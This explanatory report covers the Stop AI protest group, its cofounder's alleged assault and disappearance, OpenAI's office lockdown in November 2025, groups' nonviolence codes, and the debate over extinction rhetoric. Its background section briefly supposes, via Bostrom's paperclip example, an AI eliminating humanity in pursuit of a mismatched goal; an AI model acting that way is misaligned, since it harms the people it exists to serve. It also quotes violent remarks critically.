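# The Stop AI cofounder episode and the OpenAI office lockdown of November 2025

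## Stop AI, its cofounder and the events of November 2025

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that campaigns for a permanent, worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence. Its members practise civil disobedience, which means they openly and deliberately break the law without violence, for example by blocking a door, and accept arrest for it. In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, one of the group's two founders, allegedly assaulted its leader, told him he was finished with nonviolence, and disappeared. Callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to kill people at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI publicly disavowed him. No news outlet has reported that Kirchner attacked anyone at OpenAI, then or since.

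### Superintelligence and the extinction claim

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No such system exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a nearer milestone. Morgan (2026), a profile of the protest movement in the magazine UnHerd, describes it as AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI is trying to build AGI and sets the bar somewhat higher, at systems "generally smarter than humans". Stop AI's members expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. An AI that does AI research better than the best human expert could design its own successor, which could design a better one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

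The usual argument for expecting extinction is that a system vastly more capable than people, pursuing an aim that does not quite match human values, may remove people because they are in the way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and keeps making them even if that means eliminating humanity. The AI needs neither malice nor consciousness to do this. Other researchers worry more about people misusing AI, for instance to start wars or spread disease.

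In an undated proposal, Stop AI points out that humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct. It argues that nobody should ever build a smarter-than-human system, because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever. Stop AI is arguing that extinction cannot be ruled out, and it doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. For an estimate, the group's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humans at 10% to 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). His figure is a personal judgement, and experts disagree widely about the risk, but the worry is not a fringe one. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all put the danger of extinction from AI on a level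 with pandemics and nuclear war.

Stop AI's members stood apart on timing. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers, told reporters in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants believed in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", according to a December report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED.

### The group and its founders

Stop AI wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI models and destroy the ones that exist. The group counts any model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, as general-purpose. Governments would first outlaw every neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about the amount used for GPT-4. The limit would later fall to 10¹², ten trillion times lower. Stop AI concedes that such a large cut, made suddenly, could bring down infrastructure, but it prefers that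 to extinction. It also wants governments to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to control computer hardware as they control supplies for nuclear weapons.

To get there, the group hopes to draw 3.5% of the population, or roughly 12 million people in the United States, into peaceful protest. It takes this threshold from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on how movements succeed. The group had about four full-time members and 15 part-time volunteers by an early press count, and just under 400 people had joined its server on the chat service Discord by late 2025. The proposal also describes a shortcut that a group this size could attempt, in which a few people repeatedly barricade the entrances of AI offices and data centres.

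Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Kirchner, who was 27 when he disappeared, had studied neuroscience and worked as an electrical engineering technician, and he moved from Seattle to start the group. Reichstadter, then in his mid-forties, had a long record of civil disobedience for other causes. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. For a time, most of the group's few core members lived together in a house in West Oakland.

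The two men had met through PauseAI, a network that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023 to campaign for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on animal welfare, runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Both organisations keep to the law. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* gives PauseAI's account, which is that Kirchner and Reichstadter set up their own group because the leadership would not let them carry out illegal actions. Elmore told the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman 2026). The accounts differ on whether the founders left or Elmore expelled them, but agree that the split was over illegal action. PauseAI US says that it has not worked with Stop AI since the new group began, although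 Kirchner had helped to organise a PauseAI protest in 2024.

Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, became Stop AI's elected leader in autumn 2025 and is the man Kirchner allegedly assaulted. Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, met the two founders at a pro-Palestine demonstration, and now sits on Stop AI's leadership council. Remmelt Ellen advises the group. After Kirchner vanished, Ellen publicly urged other activists to look for him and to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

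Reichstadter's standing in the group during these weeks is less clear. Morgan reports that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and Stop AI has since announced that it removed both founders that year. But KQED still counted him as a member in December 2025, and some months later *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, published by the local news site Gazetteer SF, called him the best-known activist affiliated with the group. He remained a defendant alongside Kirchner and Kaufmyn throughout, which may explain some of the confusion.

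### The blockades and the trial

Between October 2024 and February 2025, members of Stop AI repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. On 22 February 2025, a Saturday when the headquarters was closed, Kirchner addressed the crowd through a bullhorn while Reichstadter locked the front door with a steel chain through its handles. Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and others then sat in front of the door until police detained several of them. Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours over the protests. The three admitted obstructing the company's business and wanted a trial because it would put the extinction claim before a jury. They also wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a witness. On 3 November 2025, a member of their defence team walked onto a San Francisco stage where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach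 Steve Kerr and served him with a subpoena to testify. The scene quickly went viral, according to an SFGATE report excerpted in Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. The trial was due to open on 5 December.

### Dates, 28 October to 22 November 2025

- **28 October:** Stop AI elects Hall as its leader.
- **3 November:** The defence team serves the subpoena on Altman.
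- **November, before the 21st:** Kirchner storms out of a planning meeting, comes back to ask for access to the group's money and, by Hall's account, hits him when he refuses.
- **21 November, 8 a.m.:** The defendants have called a press conference on the courthouse steps, with Kirchner among the speakers named in the invitation; he goes missing that morning, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.
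- **21 November:** Kirchner misses a court hearing in the blockade case, and Judge Maria Evangelista issues a bench warrant for his arrest.
- **21 November:** Callers warn the police about Kirchner, and OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices.
- **22 November:** Stop AI publishes a statement on the social network X about the alleged assault and its fears of what Kirchner might do. (Transformer dates the statement a day earlier.)

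### Where matters stand

Kirchner was still missing as of the latest reports, in July 2026. When Kaufmyn's trial opened earlier that year, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since November 2025. Asked about him outside City Hall, Kaufmyn turned to the camera streaming the event, told Kirchner that the group was worried about him, and appealed to him to get in touch.

No report says that prosecutors have charged Kirchner over the alleged assault or the alleged threats. The only known charges against him are the misdemeanours from the blockades. A judge issued the bench warrant because he missed a court hearing on 21 November, not because of what he allegedly did to Hall or allegedly planned to do at OpenAI.

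The blockade case went ahead without him. A judge threw out the Altman subpoena in December 2025, and the court postponed the trial, at first to late January. Kaufmyn became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced, in *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, that the jury had found her guilty on four counts. According to her lawyer, the judge dismissed one of them, interference with a business, on free-speech grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, and she expected to serve seven, starting on 14 August, as Gazetteer SF reported in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The news programme Democracy Now! described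 her as the first person believed to have been jailed for protesting against AI development.

### What the record rests on

Nearly everything known about the days before 21 November comes from other members of Stop AI, especially Hall. He is both the obvious witness to the alleged assault and its alleged victim. He had also taken over the leadership only weeks earlier, so his account of what Kirchner wanted comes from one side of a quarrel about the group's direction. Some of the members plainly wish Kirchner well, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible, but none of the members' accounts have been tested in court.

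The main source for the lockdown is a Wired report, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, which drew on leaked internal messages. Such messages are good evidence of what OpenAI told its staff that afternoon, but much weaker evidence of what Kirchner had said or done, because the company was passing on a warning it had received.

The most serious allegation against Kirchner became public through the police. According to Goldman, people who called them on 21 November said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and a police bulletin then treated him as a possible danger to the company. Officers took the calls seriously enough to issue the bulletin, but it does not independently confirm that he made the threat. Members of Stop AI, one of whom had called the police as a precaution, maintain that they know of no specific threat. The callers may have heard something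 that the other members did not, or a fear of what Kirchner might do may have been reported as a threat he had made.

Kirchner's own account is missing. KQED noted a short social media post in which he said he was no longer associated with Stop AI, and the invitation to the press conference quoted him on the duty to stop OpenAI, but neither addresses the alleged assault or the alleged threats. The words most often attributed to him, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", are known only because Hall repeated them.

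## Setting a rule of nonviolence and enforcing it

Kirchner had often said in public that he was committed to nonviolence, and his friends believed him. Stop AI had made the same commitment as a group. A rule can settle in advance what counts as violence and who should step in when a member begins to waver. With only a commitment, organisers have to work this out under pressure.

### What a rule has to settle

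Activists disagree about whether property damage, such as breaking a window, is violence. Those who prefer a narrow definition point out that no other word separates harm to people from harm to things. Those who prefer a broad one reply that arson can kill people inside the building, that owners may use force to defend their property, and that much of the public will call the damage violence anyway. A group can also forbid property damage without deciding what to call it. Stop the Money Pipeline, a coalition against fossil fuel financing, asks protesters to use no physical violence towards any person and, in a separate line, not to destroy property.

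A group that rules out violence still has to decide whether to allow lawbreaking, because a great deal of illegal protest is nonviolent. Someone who sits in a doorway until the police arrive has probably committed an offence but has hurt nobody. Some groups forbid such acts, while others base their whole strategy on them.

Speech is harder to regulate. Organisers can't always tell a joke about burning down a data centre from a plan to do it, and neither can a stranger who sees a screenshot. Banning all such talk is simple and easy to explain, but members who have begun to doubt nonviolence may then stop saying so to the people best placed to change their minds.

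Finally, someone has to decide that a member has broken the rule and impose a penalty. This is much harder with a founder of the group than with a newcomer on a chat server.

### Stop AI's rule

Stop AI counts property damage as violence but encourages nonviolent lawbreaking. Its founders drew on the American political scientist Gene Sharp, whose 1973 book *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* lists tactics including sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". The February 2025 blockade fits that tradition because protesters closed OpenAI's doors without damaging them.

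Stop AI also gives one warning to anyone who muses or jokes about violence in its chat on the messaging app Signal, and bans them if they do it again. It is not clear when the group adopted this procedure, but the prohibition itself is older than the events of November 2025. Techdirt quotes an article from the end of 2024 in which both Stop AI and PauseAI said they did not permit "even joking about violence".

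Stop AI promises in its proposal, written no later than September 2025, that it will never turn violent and will condemn anyone who does. The proposal names nobody to receive complaints and sets no penalty. The group can also condemn violence only after it has happened, which is too late to prevent it.

Stop AI defends its promise of nonviolence mainly by arguing that nonviolence works better than violence. It cites Chenoweth's finding that peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones, and it argues that violence will not work, though it concedes that peaceful civil disobedience may not work either. This makes the rule fragile, because a member who stops believing that peaceful protest can succeed loses much of the reason to follow it. Hall said Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and did not think nonviolence was working, which fits this pattern.

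The climate movement Extinction Rebellion gives its members a second, moral reason to be nonviolent. Its British branch says in *Nonviolence*, a page of the movement's guide for activists, that it chose nonviolent action "out of principle" as well as for its record of success. In an earlier version, from December 2024, the branch called nonviolence "simply morally the right thing to do". Members who accept the moral reason still have grounds not to hurt anyone even if they lose hope of winning.

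### A founder's post about a bullet

In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger AGI developers were creating, many of those developers "would have a bullet put through their head". Techdirt reproduced the post in its article on Kirchner's disappearance.

The sentence describes killing AI developers as a reasonable precaution. Although it is conditional and does not urge anyone to shoot, it is musing about violence on any ordinary reading. A volunteer who wrote it in the Signal chat should have received a warning under the group's rule.

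On the public record, Stop AI never applied its speech rule to a founder. No report describes a warning to Reichstadter or any other penalty, though a colleague may have spoken to him privately. The 2024 article that quoted the ban on joking about violence also reproduced his post, so both were public by the end of that year. He remained a central figure for at least eight more months, and neither Morgan nor Stop AI, in its later announcement as Goldman reports it, connects his departure with the post.

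The group's size and structure help explain this. The two founders made up about half of its full-time members, and Hall had not yet taken over as leader. A volunteer who objected to the post would have had to complain to Reichstadter himself or to his closest ally.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, acted differently in a comparable case. In 2025 it hired the podcast host John Sherman as director of public engagement. Transformer reported that the Center soon parted ways with him, after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. The Center's decision was easier because it was an employer dealing with a new recruit, but it does show that an organisation in the same movement was willing to enforce a limit on violent speech by a prominent person.

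### How other groups write and enforce their rules

PauseAI US does most of its enforcement before a protest begins. It described its practice in a statement issued within days of the lockdown. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers plan each protest with the authorities and any security staff at the site. They inspect the signs and reject any whose words or images, such as blood, could suggest violence, even by accident. They also forbid figurative language that someone could take as a threat, and they assign a volunteer to keep the crowd from blocking the pavement.

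Applying these checks takes little judgement about anyone's state of mind, because they concern things an organiser can see. PauseAI US would not have allowed Reichstadter's post on a sign under these checks, whatever he meant by it. But they cover only the group's own events and volunteers, and a person can hold PauseAI's views for years without attending a protest or signing anything.

The international organisation, PauseAI, has a separate pledge for demonstrators, the *Protesters Code of Conduct*. Demonstrators promise to avoid verbal and physical aggression, comply with the law and report threatening behaviour to organisers or the police at once. A clause headed "Action over doom" commits them to constructive dialogue and practical solutions.

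PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* covers everything the organisation runs, including its online forums. Members report problems to a named safeguarding contact, who can respond with anything from an informal conversation to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. While looking into a complaint, the contact may also suspend someone or restrict their access to certain channels, and PauseAI specifies that these interim measures are not findings of fault. Stop AI's moderators could only warn or ban people. A wider range of responses makes it easier to act early, because the contact can talk to someone about a worrying remark without having to decide whether it deserves punishment.

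PauseAI's code also covers complaints against the group's own leaders. Members are supposed to take concerns about senior staff, or about the safeguarding contact, to an outside adviser or a board member. This procedure is meant to fix the weakness that Reichstadter's post exposed in Stop AI, but the May 2026 version of the code still listed the name of that adviser or board member as "to be confirmed".

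Extinction Rebellion relies more on people at the scene. In its protest code, the group bans weapons, masks and violence, "physical or verbal", and asks activists to hold themselves accountable for their actions. At large actions, trained de-escalators in white high-visibility vests try to calm confrontations before they turn violent. The group calls this method highly successful but publishes no figures with the claim.

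Extinction Rebellion's ban on verbal violence is stricter than Stop AI's rule, which covers talk about committing violence but does not obviously cover abuse. In February 2025, according to Transformer, a Stop AI protester climbed onto the stage at an effective altruism conference, called the speaker a murderer and insulted the audience. Extinction Rebellion could reasonably treat that as verbal violence. Its code does not mention property. In the summer of 2025, two of the movement's activists sprayed slogans in chalk on the windows of Meta's New York offices, which some groups would count as damage and others as washable graffiti.

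Several of these rules can be dated only from the earliest known copy or description, so some may be older than the table suggests.

| Group | Provision | Earliest dated evidence | Known to exist before November 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | No joking about violence | End of 2024 | Yes |
| Stop AI | Promise to stay nonviolent and condemn violence | September 2025 | Yes |
| Stop AI | One warning, then a ban | No firm date | Not established |
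| PauseAI | No joking about violence | End of 2024 | Yes |
| PauseAI US | Lawful protest only | The 2024 split with Stop AI's founders | Yes |
| PauseAI US | Signed agreement, vetted signs, no figurative threats | November 2025, just after the lockdown | Probably; the group described them as existing practice |
| PauseAI | Written code requiring nonviolence and obedience to the law | February 2026 | Not established |
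| PauseAI | Duty to report threats; "Action over doom" | April 2026 | Not established |
| PauseAI | Safeguarding contact, interim measures, graduated sanctions | May 2026 | Not established |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | No physical or verbal violence; trained de-escalators | April 2025 | Yes |

PauseAI's enforcement procedures are the most detailed, but the evidence that they were written before the episode is the weakest. PauseAI may have written them in response to the episode, or may have had them for years. Either way, they are poor evidence of what the wider movement had in place when Kirchner disappeared.

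### Lawful protest or civil disobedience

Stop AI and PauseAI US split partly over how to keep a movement peaceful. Elmore's side holds that obeying the law is the clearest barrier against violence. Legislators and courts define that barrier, so a few frightened activists cannot move it when they become impatient. It also gives organisers an early warning, because a member of a law-abiding group who chains a door has already broken the rules, and the organisers can act long before anyone is hurt. The same act shows only commitment in a group whose policy is to block doors. Elmore told Goldman that her aim was "democratic change through democratic means".

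Stop AI's members answer that lawful protest leaves the most alarmed people with too little to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five co-leaders, told Goldman in April 2026 that its nonviolent organising had become even more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". To someone who believes that extinction is a few years away, holding an approved sign without blocking the pavement may seem far too mild. A blockade lets that person take a risk and make a sacrifice without harming anyone.

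The group also believes that blockades work. In its proposal, it credits Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, with ending new oil and gas licences in the United Kingdom through roadblocks and barricades that involved far less than 1% of the population. That gives the blockades too much credit, because ending new licences was a manifesto promise of the Labour Party, which won the 2024 election, and many other organisations had campaigned for it.

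Kirchner's case complicates both sides' arguments. He had taken part in civil disobedience for more than a year, so having a nonviolent outlet did not prevent the alleged assault. Elmore can also point out that her organisation had refused to let him break the law and had parted from him long before. But members describe him as despairing of the movement's progress, and a stricter rule about doors might not have relieved that despair. His case alone can't show whether such a rule would have helped or led him to give up on peaceful protest sooner.

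Activists were still having this argument at the end of 2026. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, a report for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates feel and their openness to drastic measures. When the report appeared on 2 December, a 22-year-old man was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, where Reichstadter had held a 30-day hunger strike in 2025. Hunger strikes don't fit well into either side's scheme, because they endanger the protester but threaten no one else and need not break any law. None of the codes compared here deals with them.

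### Research on nonviolent discipline

Political scientists use the term nonviolent discipline for how far a movement's members keep to nonviolence in practice, including under provocation or despair. The research that Stop AI cites instead examines whether whole campaigns succeed. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. These figures do not show how a group can keep a desperate member peaceful. The campaigns sought to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence, so it is also uncertain how far the result applies to banning a technology.

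Jonathan Pinckney's 2016 monograph, *Making or Breaking Nonviolent Discipline in Civil Resistance Movements*, combines statistical analysis with case studies of three uprisings against post-communist governments, in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. The Serbian and Georgian uprisings stayed largely peaceful, while the Kyrgyz one ended in rioting and looting. In Serbia, the youth movement Otpor had spent a long time training its activists in nonviolent methods. The Kyrgyz protests grew quickly, often out of the followings of local politicians, and their participants had much less training. This suggests that training and habit matter more than a written promise. But the three countries differed in many other ways, and crowds facing riot police are very different from a group with a handful of full-time members.

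A 2011 study by the psychologist Nicole Tausch and colleagues bears more closely on Sizemore's argument. They surveyed 332 German students about protests against tuition fees, 156 Muslims in India about their group's disadvantage and 466 British Muslims about foreign policy. Anger was linked to support for conventional protest, but less strongly, or not at all, to support for more extreme action. Contempt for the other side predicted support for more extreme action, as did low confidence that ordinary collective action would work.

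If that holds for AI protesters, the danger lies less in anger than in contempt and hopelessness. Civil disobedience could then reduce that danger by making people feel effective, or increase it if months of blockades and arrests change nothing. The surveys measured attitudes and intentions at a single point in time, so they cannot show that giving someone a blockade to join would make violence less likely. A proper test of the dispute between Elmore and Sizemore would follow similar people in lawful and lawbreaking groups over time and compare their outcomes, which none of these three studies did.

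### The attack on Altman's home in April 2026

Both groups had to apply their rules to a harder case five months after the lockdown. Prosecutors allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home and set fire to an exterior gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The attack injured no one. Police arrested him and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Investigators say he wrote in the document that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill.

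Four days after the attack, Stop AI said on X that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum several months earlier, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He received a firm yes and never posted there again. PauseAI confirmed in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had also belonged to its public Discord server for about two years, where he had posted 34 messages. Both groups condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member. Elmore added that the server was separate from PauseAI US's organising channels.

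State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and with attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. After that hearing, Ward said Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures and had acted in a mental health crisis, with no desire to harm, according to the Associated Press (2026).

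The latest report on the case, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), is from 8 July. That day, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the accused receives treatment. His lawyers were not seeking diversion at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

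In the forum exchange, the speech rule worked as intended. Moreno-Gama learned that Stop AI would not allow talk of violence on its forum, and the group says none appeared. The rule denied him an audience there for whatever he had in mind and spared other members from reading it. Stop AI had good reason to show that its rules worked when it gave this account, but the account is specific, and nothing in Goldman's article contradicts it.

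The same answer ended the only conversation the group is known to have had with him, and nobody is reported to have asked why he wanted to know. Once he went quiet, Stop AI had no further chance to notice a change in him or argue with him. A ban would have had the same effect. A speech rule can limit what people write in one place, but it can't change what they believe, and it may drive away the most worrying people from those who could have recognised the danger.

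A moderator could have given the same firm yes and then sent him a private message asking what lay behind the question. That would have taken a few minutes and might well have achieved nothing, since he could have ignored the message or given a harmless reply. Calling the police over the question alone would have been much harder to justify, because a cautious newcomer might ask the same thing to learn the rules, and nearly everyone who asks it will never hurt anybody.

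PauseAI's moderators had more material, but still only 34 messages from Moreno-Gama in two years, or about one every three weeks. PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence, although one was flagged as "ambiguous". On 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after the OpenAI lockdown, Moreno-Gama wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." When he posted it, the message could have been read as an appeal to phone a senator, though it looks ominous in light of the later charges. A filter strict enough to catch it would also catch a lot of ordinary campaigning.

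PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, in a copy from June 2026, says moderators must pass concerns to the safeguarding contact. Members may raise a concern without being certain that anything is wrong. The signs to look for include distress, fear and sudden changes in behaviour. Most of the guidance is about protecting participants from harassment and abuse. The contact can go to the police if there is a risk of serious harm, but the list of warning signs does not mention a participant who may be about to hurt someone outside the group.

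## Speaking of imminent extinction without inviting violence

Stop AI's rules limited what members could say about hurting people but not how they could describe the danger of AI, which they described starkly. Their slogans included "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!", according to Techdirt. City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the group's website as seeking a ban "to prevent human extinction in 1-3 years". At one protest, a person in a robot costume with an OpenAI logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

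Kaufmyn was more careful when she told reporters there was a "credible risk" of extinction within that period. That qualification is hard to fit into a chant, and a passer-by who read only the banners would have got the message that everyone was certain to die unless OpenAI closed.

Stop AI also accused OpenAI of meaning to kill people. It described its blockades as a way to slow the company's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". While promoting the October 2024 blockade, Reichstadter wrote of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." The group's own argument doesn't support this accusation, because if a superintelligence killed everyone, the engineers who built it would die too. Those engineers may be gambling with other people's lives, but that fits an accusation of recklessness, which is already grave, rather than attempted murder, which normally requires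 an intention to kill.

### Kirchner's interviews

Kirchner talked in the same way while repeatedly promising nonviolence. In October 2024, in an episode of John Sherman's podcast *For Humanity* called "Go to Jail to Stop AI", he said that the group's members did not care about their criminal records because they would be "dead here pretty soon" or humans would have handed over control to machines. A post promoting the episode quoted him as saying, "I'm willing to DIE for this." He also wanted to find "an aggressive prosecutor" who would charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people.

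Elsewhere he said that fear for the people he loved was "the primary emotional thing driving us". Wired's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quoted a 2024 Stop AI press release in which he said he would find life "not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs.

Each of these remarks had a peaceful meaning when he made it, though they sound ominous now. Leaders of nonviolent movements have often said they would die for their cause, which is different from saying they would kill for it. Asking for a prosecutor is asking for the law to act. Someone who plans to be arrested almost has to be indifferent to a criminal record. But together the remarks describe a man who, by his own account, no longer gave much weight to prison or even to his own survival. An audience in 2024 had no way to tell whether that would make him a brave protester or a dangerous one.

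Sherman deleted the episode after Kirchner disappeared. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, had already downloaded a copy, and much of what is publicly known about the episode comes from that copy.

### The debate over radicalisation

Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In early December 2024, almost a year before the lockdown, she asked on Twitter whether the Stop AI movement was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Theodore Kaczynski, who spent nearly 20 years mailing bombs in a campaign against modern technology. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence, and she does not accuse the movement's leaders of calling for it.

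Ordinary views about self-defence strengthen her argument. Most people accept that a bystander may use force against a killer if the killing is imminent and nothing else will stop it. In its slogans, Stop AI called developers murderers and warned that death was close, and its members complained that governments were doing nothing. Someone who believed all of that would already hold most of the premises for using force. The group was therefore relying on its promise of nonviolence to keep people from a conclusion that its other statements pointed towards.

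City Journal puts more weight on the influence of a person's community. It describes a disaffected young man, preoccupied with abstract risks and sure of his own righteousness, in a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes". It credits Stop AI with breaking the pattern by going to the police. But the article also calls Kirchner "an actual would-be assassin", which nobody has established. It says he wanted the group's money to buy a weapon, whereas Stop AI said only that he demanded money and that the man he allegedly hit was afraid Kirchner might get a weapon.

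Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes two ways that talk of imminent extinction could lead to violence. It could make violence seem righteous, because almost any act looks small beside the death of everyone. It could also frighten people so badly that they stop thinking rationally. An argument might change the mind of someone who thinks violence is righteous, but it is unlikely to calm someone who is terrified.

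Some of the criticism came from inside Stop AI. Ellen, the group's adviser, asked activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027, but he did not present such slogans as the sole cause of what had happened. He also said he felt responsible for not noticing that Kirchner might go so far.

The argument intensified after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas had consequences. Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* that Lehane criticised two extremes: people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes, and "doomers", who in his view have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He wanted AI companies to explain the technology's benefits better.

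Lehane has an obvious interest in blaming his company's critics, though that doesn't make him wrong. A stronger objection is that his own chief executive helped to popularise the warning. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If such warnings radicalise people, those from the head of an AI company should be among the most persuasive. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, accordingly directs much of her criticism at executives in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She wants companies to keep disclosing risks, but in sober, factual language.

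People who warn about extinction reply that critics hold them to a double standard. Americans don't usually blame a whole political movement when one person murders a legislator or a commentator in its name. Environmentalists have warned a far larger audience of catastrophe for decades, and the few who turned to sabotage mostly attacked property. But the campaign against abortion is a less comfortable precedent. Some people who bombed clinics said they were preventing the murder of unborn children, which is very close in form to saying that OpenAI is murdering everyone.

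In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) argues that people are not morally responsible for violence they neither support nor meant to encourage. Their speech can still make violence more likely, however, and a conscientious speaker would want to know if it does. Wright applies the same test to the industry, where Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $50 million to a political fund that fights AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright sees no reason to think that warnings of extinction did more to provoke the attack than the impression that rich people were blocking any lawful response to those warnings.

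In Goldman's article, Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warns against lumping groups that want to regulate AI together with extremists who want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks dismissing such groups can make matters worse. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about how employers were introducing the machines. On this view, telling activists to be quiet could increase the danger by persuading the angriest of them that peaceful speech is useless.

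### "If everyone will die, anything is justified"

Critics of the movement often argue that its beliefs would justify violence even if its leaders condemn it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argues that larger harms can justify more extreme responses, and that no harm is larger than extinction. It asks when patience becomes a moral failure if petitions and lobbying fail while the companies keep building, and says that no prominent figure in the movement has answered.

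Eliezer Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known pessimist and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, did answer, arguing in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026) that desperation doesn't make violence work. A parent whose child has terminal cancer can kill a hundred puppies, he writes, and the child will still have cancer. It makes no difference how sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

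Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20%, and someone is considering an attack on an AI company. The attack has a 5% chance of slowing the field enough to lower the danger by one percentage point. It also has a 50% chance of discrediting the campaign for a worldwide ban, which would raise the danger by half a point. The average effect is

(0.50 × 0.5) − (0.05 × 1) = 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.20 percentage points.

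The attack therefore makes extinction slightly more likely. In a world of eight billion people, an increase of 0.2 percentage points means 16 million more expected deaths, before counting anyone hurt in the attack itself. If the same danger threatened only a town of 8,000, the attack would add 16 expected deaths, so the expected harm rises in proportion to the number of people at risk.

Different numbers would reverse the answer. If the chance of discrediting the campaign were only 5%, the danger would fall by 0.025 percentage points, and the attack would save two million lives by this calculation. The answer depends on whether violence raises or lowers the danger. The size of the catastrophe multiplies that effect but doesn't determine its direction, so "everyone will die" doesn't imply "anything is justified" without a further claim that the violence would help.

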